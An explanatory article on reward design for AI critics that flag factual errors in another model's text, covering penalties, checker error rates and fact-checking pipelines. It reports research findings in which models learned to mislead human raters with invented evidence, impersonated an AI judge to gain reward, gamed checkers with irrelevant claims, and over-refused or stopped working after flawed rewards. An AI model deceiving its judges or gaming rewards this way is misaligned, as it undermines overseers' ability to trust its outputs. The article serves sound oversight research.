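# Rewarding AI critics for verified factual errors and penalising false accusations

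## What are the proposer, the critic and a verified contradiction?

In AI training, a critic is a language model that looks for errors in what another model, the proposer, has written. Some training schemes reward the critic for pointing out a factual error that a check against evidence confirms. If the accusation is false, the critic loses reward or gets none.

Suppose someone asks the proposer for a short life of Marie Curie, and it writes:

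> Marie Curie (1867–1934) grew up in Warsaw. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921.

The 1921 date is wrong, because Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911. The critic reads the text and makes an accusation, which is a statement that one particular claim is false. In this case, it says the 1921 date is false. A checker, which might be a program that searches an encyclopaedia, then looks up the claim and finds 1911. The claim conflicts with the evidence, so the accusation counts as a verified contradiction. The critic gains reward and the proposer loses it. If the critic had challenged the 1903 date instead, the checker would have found that date correct, and the critic would have lost reward for making a false accusation.

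The conflicting evidence can also come from the proposer's own text. If the biography had added that Curie won her second Nobel eight years after her first, the critic could have compared that sentence with the two dates, and simple arithmetic would have confirmed the contradiction. Such a contradiction proves that at least one of the claims is false, but not which one.

Wu and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly this arrangement for biographies in *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic). Their critic must pick one sentence, give a reason, and state the wrong claim in at most eight words. In the prompt's worked example, a biography says Einstein was born in New York City, and the critic correctly objects that he was born in Ulm. The checker confirms that the claim appears in the sentence, then tests it against Wikipedia. If the claim fails this test, the critic receives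 a reward of 1 and the proposer 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed.

### Why anyone wants a critic

The critic reduces the number of facts that need checking. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the model Qwen3-8B put about 34 separate facts into an eight-sentence biography before any training, and about 12 of them were wrong. Each training round covered 120 people with ten biographies each, so looking up every fact would take roughly 41,000 checks. The critic makes four accusations per biography, so checking only those takes 4,800.

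On some harder questions, a supervisor can't audit the whole answer at all. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on supervising language models, gives the example of asking a model to propose drug candidates for a new disease. The model might draw on more literature than any person could, but if it is unreliable and nobody can tell when, the answer is useless. The supervisor may still be able to settle a dispute about one claim in the answer.

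The obvious alternative is to have a judge, either a person or a model, read the answer and say whether it looks right. A judge alone trains models poorly because of how reinforcement learning works. A model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. This repeats many thousands of times. Truth affects training only through the reward, so if the judge has a weakness, outputs that exploit it score well and become more common. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining reward through faults in the reward signal instead of by doing the task.

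A model trained to win human approval can learn to mislead human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward that imitated human ratings. They then gave people three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. These people approved 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before this training and 65.1% after it. The model had barely improved at answering the questions, but it had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

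Models can learn to fool AI judges too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text impersonating the judge or an opposing critic. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that convincing a judge is often easier than solving the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained on open-ended requests can also learn to deceive the models that grade them.

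### Four outcomes, and why most accusations can be wrong

Each claim is either false or correct, and the critic either accuses it or leaves it alone, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers in the table come from an invented text with 100 claims, 5 of them false, and a critic that accuses 80% of the false claims and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Critic accuses the claim | Critic leaves it alone |
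|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | Real error flagged: 4 | Real error missed: 1 |
| Claim is correct | False accusation: 9.5 | Correct claim left alone: 85.5 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the critic finds, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. Precision is the share of its accusations that are right. This critic makes 13.5 accusations on average and 4 of them are right, so its precision is about 30%.

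That is a surprisingly bad result for a critic with such respectable-looking rates. The cause is the base rate, the share of claims that are false to begin with. Correct claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1, so a small error rate on the correct claims produces more accusations than a high success rate on the false ones. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of claims that are false, $r$ is recall, and $f$ is the share of correct claims that the critic wrongly flags. In the example $b$ is 0.05, $r$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.1.

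The formula also shows that reducing false accusations would raise precision more than catching more errors would. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 30% to 34%, while cutting the share of correct claims wrongly flagged from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%. It is easy to maximise precision or recall if the other is ignored. A critic that accuses all 100 claims has perfect recall but 5% precision, and one that makes a single accusation it is sure of can have perfect precision while missing four of the five errors.

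Precision also depends on the proposer's error rate. The untrained Qwen3-8B got about 35 in every 100 facts wrong. The same imaginary critic would be right 81% of the time on text like that, but only about 7% of the time on text with one false claim in 100. So a critic's precision can fall simply because the proposer got better. This may partly explain why, by the sixteenth round of Wu and colleagues' biography training, the checker was finding about six in ten of the accused facts to be correct. Their prompt requires the critic to name an error every time, however few remain.

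A critic with low precision can still be useful if a checker verifies its accusations. In the 100-claim example, checking the critic's 13.5 accusations finds four of the five errors, while checking the same number of randomly chosen claims would find fewer than one. Without the checker, if every accusation reduced the proposer's reward, the proposer would be penalised for 9.5 correct claims and only 4 false ones.

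Some evidence suggests how much harm an unchecked false accusation can do. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", using another model's verdict as the reward. In one set-up, the judging model rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The trained model then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals whose answers it had known before training. The experiment had no critic, but wrongly rejecting a correct answer affects the reward in the same way as an unchecked false accusation.

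Papers use some terms differently. A critic's false positive is an accusation against a correct claim, but Wen and colleagues use the phrase for nearly the opposite, a wrong answer that a person approves. In work on factual writing, "precision" usually describes the writer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it for the share of a text's claims that evidence supports.

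### Training two models against each other

If the critic is fixed, the proposer can learn how it behaves, so many schemes train both. In self-play, a single model takes both roles and learns from both. Kenton and colleagues did this in their mathematics experiments. They used separate prompts to have the model solve a problem and critique the solution, and updated it using both kinds of output. Wu and colleagues used a close variant of self-play, with two separate models that started as copies of the same one.

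The rewards in such games are often zero-sum, meaning that whatever the critic gains the proposer loses. Strictly speaking, many of these games are constant-sum, meaning that the two rewards add up to a fixed total, which is 1 in the biography scheme. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight verdicts on each solution and gave the proposer the fraction in its favour and the critic the rest, so if six verdicts favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Subtracting a half from each reward would make the sum zero without changing what either side should do to win. Zero-sum rewards are attractive because neither side can gain by going easy on the other, but a wrong verdict still rewards the wrong side.

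### Checkers and judges

It matters a great deal whether the verdict comes from a checker or a judge. A checker tests the disputed claim against a source, a calculation or a program's output. A judge reads the answer and the critique and decides who is right, so the way they are written can sway the result. Suppose an answer correctly says that Curie won the physics prize in 1903, and the critic insists, in capital letters, that the date is a catastrophic error. Looking the date up in an encyclopaedia gives the same result however forcefully the critic writes, but a judge who doesn't know the date might well accept the accusation.

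A critic that faces a checker gets no reward for a lie unless the checker makes a mistake. By contrast, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic in their judged game to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the solution is correct. They accept that this critic may lie because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training.

In their mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained the same starting model either with a judge alone or with a checker that compared its final answer with a reference answer. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 77.3% with the checker and 72.6% with the judge alone. However, the checker needed reference answers, and people use judges mainly when they have none.

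Checkers have faults too. Amatya and colleagues re-ran five methods for training models to write factually. One method's reward counted a claim as correct whenever evidence supported it, even if the claim was irrelevant, and 36% of the biographies from that method contained true claims unrelated to the request. This is reward hacking that involves no persuasion. The line between a checker and a judge that can be persuaded also blurs in practice, since many automatic fact-checkers use a language model to compare a claim with the passages a search returns. Such a model still works as a checker as long as it sees the claim and the evidence but not the critic's arguments. Its verdict can be wrong, though, and the reward depends on that verdict even when it is. Amatya and colleagues also found that changing the evidence source or the grading model affected the scores more than any of the training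 methods did.

When only a judge is available, researchers usually test whether the critic helps by comparing against consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer before the judge and no critic replies. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use the term "open consultancy" for the version in which the proposer defends an answer it came up with itself. Bowman describes an older version in which the consultant is assigned an answer, which may be wrong, and wins only if the judge picks it. When people played all the roles and the questions were about long stories, adding an opponent raised the judges' accuracy by about 10 percentage points over this older version.

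Adding the opponent turns consultancy into debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models train by arguing against each other before a weaker judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Amplification, also proposed in 2018, strengthens the supervisor instead. She splits a hard question into parts, gives them to AI assistants and combines their answers, much as an editor with a thousand-page life of Curie might give each chapter to a different researcher. Both methods are meant for supervisors less capable than the systems they supervise, and for questions that no encyclopaedia entry can settle.

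## How large should the penalty for a false accusation be?

The penalty for a false accusation determines how sure a critic must be before accusing a claim is worth it. Suppose the critic gains $b$ when the checker confirms an accusation, loses $c$ when the checker rejects it, and gets zero for staying silent. If the chance of confirmation is $q$, an accusation earns on average

$$q\,b-(1-q)\,c$$

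and this beats silence exactly when

$$q>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If $c=b$, the critic should accuse when the probability of confirmation is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% if $c=3b$ and to 90% if $c=9b$. Only the ratio of $c$ to $b$ matters, so a reward of 1 with a penalty of 3 sets the same threshold as a reward of 10 with a penalty of 30.

In the invented 100-claim text, the critic made an average of 4 correct accusations and 9.5 false ones, so its average reward would be $4b-9.5c$, which is negative when $c$ exceeds about $0.42b$. If $c=b$, the critic would get more reward by making no accusations, and more still by making only those that are more likely right than wrong.

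A developer can set the threshold to $t$ by choosing $c=b\,t/(1-t)$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose the same arithmetic for answering questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (They list a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Agarwal, Lin and colleagues model a critic directly in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026). Their formula also subtracts $a$ for every accusation, right or wrong, which raises the threshold to $(a+c)/(b+c)$.

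*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that, ideally, a model that knows its chance of being right and answers only when that chance is above the threshold will have an accuracy of at least the threshold on the questions it answers. For a critic, $c=3b$ should then give a precision of at least 75%. Real models follow such rules loosely. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told Gemma 27B how confident it had to be before answering. A one-point rise in the model's confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

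A low threshold for accusing is sometimes better. Suppose a reliable checker tests every accusation, each check costs $k$, and catching a false claim is worth $v$. A confirmed accusation then gains $v-k$ and a rejected one loses $k$, so the developer should want the critic to accuse whenever the probability that a claim is false exceeds $k/v$ (own derivation). If catching an error is worth twenty checks, that threshold is 5% and the right penalty is only $b/19$. Most of the critic's accusations might then be false, which does little harm while the checker filters them. Heavier penalties make sense when false accusations do more harm, for example because people will read them unchecked.

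### What silence pays

Silence doesn't have to pay zero. Let $s$ be the reward for leaving a correct claim alone and $m$ the penalty for leaving a false one alone. If the checker never errs and the claim has probability $p$ of being false, accusing it beats silence when (own derivation)

$$p>\frac{c+s}{b+c+s+m}.$$

Rewarding a critic for correctly staying silent therefore has the same effect on the threshold as raising the penalty for false accusations. Penalising it for missed errors has the same effect as raising the reward for finding real errors.

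*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) gives a simple example. Its critic must label one step of a mathematical solution correct or incorrect, and it earns +1 if the label is right and −1 if it is wrong. Labelling a step correct counts as staying silent. All four variables in the formula equal 1, so the threshold for making an accusation is 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues used less regular rewards. Their proposer wrote Python programs, and their critic either wrote a single test meant to expose a bug or abstained. They drew up eight sets of rewards, including these:

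| Reward set | Bug caught | False accusation | Silence on correct code | Silence on faulty code | Threshold (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | +1 | −1 | +0.05 | 0 | 51% |
| Audit-seeking | +1.7 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.2 | 22% |
| False-positive-averse | +0.75 | −1.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 71% |

A critic trained on the default set alone almost stopped making accusations, even though the set looks balanced. A little over halfway through training, it was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's improvement, which left the critic with less to gain from looking for bugs. That is probably not the whole explanation, because about 60% of the proposer's samples on held-out problems were still faulty programs at the end. The critic had to prove a bug by writing a working test, and it lost 2 points if the test was invalid, so a critic that was fairly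 sure of a bug but bad at writing tests could still do better by abstaining. The thresholds in the table leave this out, because they assume that the critic can prove any bug it suspects. This was a single training run, so the collapse might not recur.

Rewarding silence also creates extra work. Someone has to check the claims the critic did not flag to know whether its silence was right, and the critic was meant to make those checks unnecessary. Agarwal and colleagues propose reviewing a random share of the answers the critic did not flag. If reviewers check one in ten, a penalty of 10 for a missed error has the same average effect as a penalty of 1 with full review.

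### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose the checker confirms true accusations at rate $h$ and false ones at rate $e$. If the critic gives a claim probability $p$ of being false, the chance of confirmation is

$$q=p\,h+(1-p)\,e.$$

This puts limits on the penalty (own derivation). Take a claim that the critic knows to be correct. The checker will still confirm an accusation against it with probability $e$, so accusing it pays on average unless $c$ exceeds $b\,e/(1-e)$. With a smaller penalty, the critic gains by accusing everything. Now take a claim that the critic knows to be false. The checker confirms that accusation only with probability $h$, so if $c$ exceeds $b\,h/(1-h)$, the critic does better to stay silent even about errors it is certain of. A workable penalty has to satisfy

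$$\frac{b\,e}{1-e}<c<\frac{b\,h}{1-h}.$$

With $h=0.9$ and $e=0.1$, the range runs from $0.11b$ to $9b$. The noisy-verdict formula in Agarwal and colleagues' appendix gives the same limits when accusing carries no penalty in itself and the answers are either all correct or all incorrect.

Inside the range, the critic should accuse a claim when

$$p>\frac{c/(b+c)-e}{h-e}.$$

| Penalty | Threshold with a perfect checker | Threshold with $h=0.9$, $e=0.1$ |
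|---|---|---|
| $0.11b$ | 10% | 0% |
| $b$ | 50% | 50% |
| $3b$ | 75% | 81% |
| $9b$ | 90% | 100% |

A developer may want the critic to make an accusation only when it is at least 90% sure. If the developer sets $c=9b$ on the assumption that the checker is perfect, the critic can never expect to gain by making an accusation. The checker would confirm a 90%-sure accusation only 82% of the time, so the right penalty is about $4.6b$.

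The limits also depend on the subject. Suppose that for little-known people, about whom the checker finds few sources, $h$ is 0.6 and $e$ is 0.3. The range shrinks to between $0.43b$ and $1.5b$. A penalty of $3b$ that works well for biographies of Marie Curie would stop the critic from making any accusations about obscure chemists. A developer who measures the checker's error rates by subject can set a separate penalty for each, but no penalty works if $e$ is as high as $h$.

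### When the size of the penalty makes no difference

A threshold matters only if the critic can stay silent, but the critic in *RLAC* must always name an error. Its average reward is $(b+c)\,q-c$, so its best accusation is the one most likely to be confirmed, whatever the penalty. Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 doubles them and subtracts 1, which does not change the best accusation.

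Some training algorithms also discard the size of the penalty. Wu and colleagues trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Each pair contains an accusation the checker confirmed and one it rejected. The algorithm uses only which accusation ranks higher, so a penalty of 100 would produce the same training pairs as a penalty of zero.

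Another common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes each response up or down. If the checker confirms one accusation out of four, rewards of 0 and 1 give the confirmed accusation an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. Rewards of −1 and +1 give exactly the same numbers, and so do rewards of −9 and +1. As *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves for rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages are

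$$A^{+}=\sqrt{\frac{1-u}{u}},\qquad A^{-}=-\sqrt{\frac{u}{1-u}}$$

where $u$ is the share of responses that succeed. Neither expression contains the size of the reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states the general principle: this normalisation removes any change that multiplies all the rewards by a positive constant or adds a constant to them.

Silence changes this because it adds a third outcome. Take a group of eight responses in which the checker confirms two accusations and rejects two, and the critic stays silent in the other four. The advantages then depend on the penalty (own calculation):

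| Penalty, with $b=1$ | Confirmed accusation | Silence | False accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 3 | +1.00 | +0.33 | −1.67 |

The larger penalty makes training encourage silence, but only when all three outcomes occur in the same group. If a group contains only silences and false accusations, it has just two reward values, and normalisation erases the difference between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 9.

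In groups of two, normalisation removes all effect of the penalty's size. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that it keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so each group is equivalent to a ranked pair. Suppose one response makes an accusation and the other stays silent. The accusation gets the higher reward with probability $q$ and the lower reward with probability $1-q$, and both outcomes count equally. The critic therefore learns to accuse when $q$ exceeds 50%, even if the developer chose $c=9b$ to set the threshold at 90% (own derivation). Weighting each pair by the size of its reward difference would restore the intended threshold.

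He and colleagues observed this failure in models that answered questions or abstained. An earlier method had put a confidence target in each prompt, with the matching penalty for wrong answers, but its models behaved almost the same whatever the target. He and colleagues reproduced the result with groups of eight responses, using mathematics problems and questions about short passages. Groups containing all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training, and doubling the group size did not help.

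They fixed this by still subtracting the average but no longer dividing by the standard deviation. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a four-billion-parameter model then abstained more often, going from about 19% to 49% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, changing the target again had no effect.

With very large penalties, a few mistakes could dominate training unless the reward and penalty are both scaled down. Dividing both by the same number does not change the threshold, so rewards of +0.1 and −0.9 should in theory work as well as +1 and −9. But when He and colleagues used scaled-down rewards from the start, the model failed to distinguish the targets. They had to begin with the full penalties and scale them down gradually.

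Even the successful method did badly on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the larger of the two models tested fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, although this average counts a target as a complete miss if the model answers nothing. A factual critic also has to be less confident about facts it is likely to get wrong. If it is highly confident in the wrong birthplace for a chemist, no penalty will prevent a false accusation until training has corrected that confidence.

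### Flat penalties or stated probabilities

A flat penalty treats an accusation the critic is 76% sure of the same as one it is 99% sure of. The critic could instead state the probability that the checker will confirm its accusation, and be rewarded using a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the critic gets the best average score by stating its actual estimate.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which sets the penalty to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for confirmed and 0 for rejected. Suppose the critic believes an accusation has a 70% chance of being confirmed. If it states 70%, its average penalty is $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. Overstating its confidence at 100% raises the average to 0.30, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25. If the penalty were the gap itself rather than its square, the critic would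 do best to state 100%.

On its own, the Brier score gives a critic no reason to look for errors. It could accuse a claim that is obviously correct, state a 0% chance of confirmation, and never lose anything. Damani, Puri and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem for question-answering in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by adding a point for a correct answer. Applied to a critic, the reward would be

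$$y-(r-y)^2$$

where $r$ is the stated probability and $y$ is the outcome. An honest critic with a $q$ chance of confirmation earns $q^2$ on average, so a 90% accusation is worth 0.81 and a 70% one 0.49. The critic therefore does best to pick the claim most likely to be wrong and to be honest about its chances. It also has no need for silence, since a doubtful accusation can carry a low probability.

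*Beyond Binary Rewards* shows that a proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score only if it is bounded. This excludes the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes without limit. With that score and the extra point, an accusation with even odds would earn $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average. An accusation certain to fail, honestly stated at 0%, would earn zero, so the critic would have an incentive to make the hopeless accusation instead.

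The Brier-type reward can be built from flat penalties. A flat penalty works like a bet on the accusation at some threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, where the critic gains $1-t$ if the checker confirms the accusation and loses $t$ if it doesn't. Under the Brier-type reward, the critic in effect takes one such bet at every threshold up to the probability it states, so a critic that states 70% takes every bet up to $t=0.7$. He and colleagues prove that the reward is exactly twice the total from these bets. A flat penalty suits a developer who already knows how harmful a false accusation is, while stated probabilities let whoever uses the critic choose the threshold later.

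He and colleagues tested both approaches on mathematics, science and factual questions, and neither was consistently better. Their score, taken across all the targets, rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. The model trained on stated probabilities scored higher at four billion parameters (0.173 against 0.153), and the one trained on explicit targets scored higher at thirty billion (0.188 against 0.146). The stated probabilities were also only multiples of 10%, which is too coarse to separate 82% from 88%.

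A fallible checker also distorts the probabilities a critic states, because the critic learns to predict the checker's verdict rather than whether the claim is wrong. With $h=0.9$ and $e=0.1$, the critic should state 90% for a claim it is certain is wrong and 10% for a claim it knows is correct. A developer who knows both rates can recover the critic's actual estimate from its stated probability $r$ as $(r-e)/(h-e)$ (own derivation).

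### Should serious errors pay more?

Wu and colleagues' critic earns 1 for any confirmed error, whether it is a wrong birth year or an invented criminal conviction. If the critic can make only one accusation, it will choose the one most likely to be confirmed. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to the birth year being wrong and 60% to the conviction being invented. If the reward and penalty are both 1 ($b=c=1$), challenging the birth year earns 0.9 on average and challenging the conviction earns 0.2.

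Suppose the developer decides that the conviction matters ten times as much. Multiplying only the reward by ten would make that accusation worth 5.6, but would also lower its threshold from 50% to 9%. The critic would then gain by making accusations about the most serious matters even when they were probably false. Multiplying both the reward and the penalty by ten makes the accusation worth 2, still more than the one about the birth year, and leaves the threshold at 50% (own derivation). The developer can then raise the penalty further if false accusations about serious matters do more harm.

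Somebody has to decide how serious each error is. If the critic rates its own accusations, it will gain by rating every error it is sure of as grave. An encyclopaedia can show that a date is wrong but not how much the mistake matters, so a judge has to rate it, and the critic could learn to sway the judge. A fixed list of weights, such as ten for errors about crimes and one for errors about dates, avoids this problem but will give some errors the wrong weight. Penalties for wrong answers raise a related difficulty. Ideally they would match the real harm, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users.

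*ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to reconsider answers to scientific questions, uses unequal weights for a different purpose. It gives the largest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one and the largest penalty for turning a right answer into a wrong one. Keeping a right answer gets a smaller reward, and leaving a wrong answer wrong gets only a small penalty, because a heavy one could teach the model to change its answers blindly. The weights depend on how the critique changes the answer, and a trivial mistake counts as much as a serious one.

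### Why this isn't reward shaping in the strict sense

People often call any adjustment to a reward "reward shaping". In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the term a stricter meaning: extra rewards that help a system learn faster without changing which behaviour is best. Their method assigns a number $\Phi$, called a potential, to every state the system can be in. Moving from state $x$ to state $x'$ then earns an extra

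$$\gamma\,\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards.

Suppose a critic can look for a source before it decides whether to accuse, and take $\gamma=1$. The potential is 0 at the start, 2 once the critic has found a relevant article, and 0 at the end. The critic gains 2 extra points when it finds the article and loses them when it finishes, so its extra total is zero, the same as for a critic that never looks. The early bonus can guide learning without changing which final decision is best.

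A penalty for false accusations is meant to change which decision is best. If an accusation has a 60% chance of being confirmed, the critic should make it when $c=b$ but stay silent when $c=3b$. Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee therefore doesn't cover these penalties. A developer who picks the wrong size may end up with a critic that accuses everyone or no one, however long the training runs.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found that even strict shaping can go wrong when language-model agents are trained with GRPO, which normalises the rewards. When every attempt in a group fails, all of them get the same main reward, which cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average. Only any small differences in the shaping bonus remain, and dividing by their tiny spread can magnify them until they dominate the update.

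## How is an accusation about a fact checked?

The right penalty for a false accusation depends on how often the checker errs, and every step of a check can introduce an error. In the short biography of Marie Curie, for example, the checker has to test the critic's claim that 1921 is the wrong date for her chemistry prize.

The checker first finds the accused claim in the proposer's text. Without this step, a critic could earn reward by refuting something the proposer never wrote.

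Next, the checker restates the claim so that it makes sense on its own. The sentence in the biography begins with "She" and also mentions the 1903 physics prize, so the checker replaces the pronoun, removes the other prize, and gets "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921". If the checker took "She" to mean Curie's daughter Irène, who shared the chemistry prize in 1935, it would test a claim that nobody made. Some sentences can't be restated this way. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "This" refers to. The paper's filter for ambiguous and unverifiable statements removed about 42% of the examples collected from 14 fact-checking benchmarks.

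The checker then searches for evidence. Curie toured the United States in 1921, so a search for her name and that year may return passages about the tour that never mention the chemistry prize. A second search without the disputed date should find that she won it in 1911. *RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing long documents, automates repeat searches like this. It retrieves five passages per claim, turns the claims that fail into new search queries, and repeats this up to three times.

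Finally, a language model compares the claim with the evidence. Even this simple case needs an inference, because someone who won the prize in 1911 could win it again in 1921. Frederick Sanger, for example, won the chemistry prize in both 1958 and 1980. The checker therefore needs a full list of Curie's prizes, or the background knowledge that she won only two. With either, it finds that the evidence contradicts the claim, so it confirms the accusation and the critic receives its reward.

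Some checkers skip steps to save time. *EAVer* (2026) rates its own confidence in each claim and doesn't search when it is highly confident in every claim about a person or thing. This is risky if the checker and the proposer share a misconception.

### Where claim-by-claim checking comes from

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, established this way of checking long texts. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and paid people to check every relevant one against Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the average, over the biographies it agrees to write, of

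$$\frac{\text{number of facts the source supports}}{\text{number of facts in the biography}}.$$

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Scoring whole sentences would have been too crude because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

FActScore assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, and Wu and colleagues use FActScore in their biography experiments.

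Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which they describe as having an error rate below 2%. That figure measures the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, such as 58.7% against 58.3% for ChatGPT's biographies. Wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in such an average, but a critic gains or loses reward on each accusation, so every wrong verdict matters. Min and colleagues found that the checker whose averages were closest to the human scores was not the best at judging single facts.

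### When the source is silent

A source can support a claim, contradict it, or contain nothing that settles it. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained a checker to give any of these three verdicts. In their example, a model writes that Ted Thompson was an American football coach born on 17 April 1953. The evidence gives his birthday as 17 January, which contradicts the date. It also describes him as a player and an executive, which doesn't show that he never coached, so the claim that he was a coach is unverified.

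FActScore groups contradicted and unsupported facts together as "not supported". When Min and colleagues examined 30 such facts from PerplexityAI, only 13 conflicted with a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were missing from a page that should have mentioned them if they were true, such as an actor's donations to charity. Three were labelling mistakes. For instance, Zamfir Arbore did work for the newspaper *Românul*, but this appears on the newspaper's page, not his own.

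A claim's absence from a source is good evidence of an error only if the source would probably have included the claim were it true. If Curie's Wikipedia page doesn't list a Nobel Prize, she almost certainly didn't win it, but the page might leave out a school friend's name for many reasons. Pages about obscure people may leave out most true details. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Most of that fall probably comes from real errors, since models have learned less about obscure people, but shorter Wikipedia pages may account for some of it.

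The treatment of silence can completely change what a critic learns. Suppose a source supports 95% of true claims about Curie and contradicts 95% of false ones, while for a little-known chemist both figures are 40%. The source is silent about the rest. If the reward for a confirmed accusation equals the penalty for a rejected one, the critic should accuse when the probability of error exceeds these thresholds (own calculation):

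| What the checker does with silence | Marie Curie | Little-known chemist |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the claim as wrong | 47% | 0% (accuse everything) |
| Counts the claim as correct | 53% | Never accuse |
| Gives neither reward nor penalty | 50% | 50% |

Under the first rule, the critic profits from accusing true claims about the chemist because the checker confirms 60% of those accusations. Under the second, even an accusation the critic is certain of fails 60% of the time. The third rule avoids both problems. If the source contradicts false claims at rate $d$ and supports true ones at rate $g$, the threshold under that rule is

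$$\frac{g\,c}{d\,b+g\,c}$$

where $b$ is again the reward and $c$ the penalty (own derivation). When $d=g$, this is the threshold for a perfect checker, $c/(b+c)$, however little the source covers. The drawback is that most accusations about the chemist now earn nothing, so a critic with a limited number of accusations will prefer well-documented subjects. The proposer can also invent details about obscure people with little risk.

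### How often checkers are wrong

In LLM-AggreFact, a widely used test, a checker is given a document and a claim and must decide whether the document supports the claim. Performance is usually measured by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report a score of 79.5% for a checker that their own company built from three commercial models. The best single model on the public leaderboard scored almost the same. Progress has been slow. On the ten datasets that Xie and colleagues used in 2025, GauntletScore averages 78.7% (own calculation), compared with 74.7% for Xie and colleagues' checker and 75.3% for GPT-4. Scores also vary by subject and format. GauntletScore scores 91% on one dataset but only 60% on ExpertQA,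 which contains answers to experts' questions.

Two of GauntletScore's component models, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If a developer used either model as the checker and treated every claim it judged unsupported as an error, the checker would confirm about 67% of true accusations and 11% of false ones. The workable penalties would then run from $0.12b$ to $2b$ (own calculation). A penalty of $3b$ would stop the critic from making any accusations. These rates come from a test that supplies the right document, so they leave out failed searches.

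GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. This rule accepts 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest model does alone, but catches 2 points fewer of the unsupported ones. That trade-off makes sense where false accusations do the most harm.

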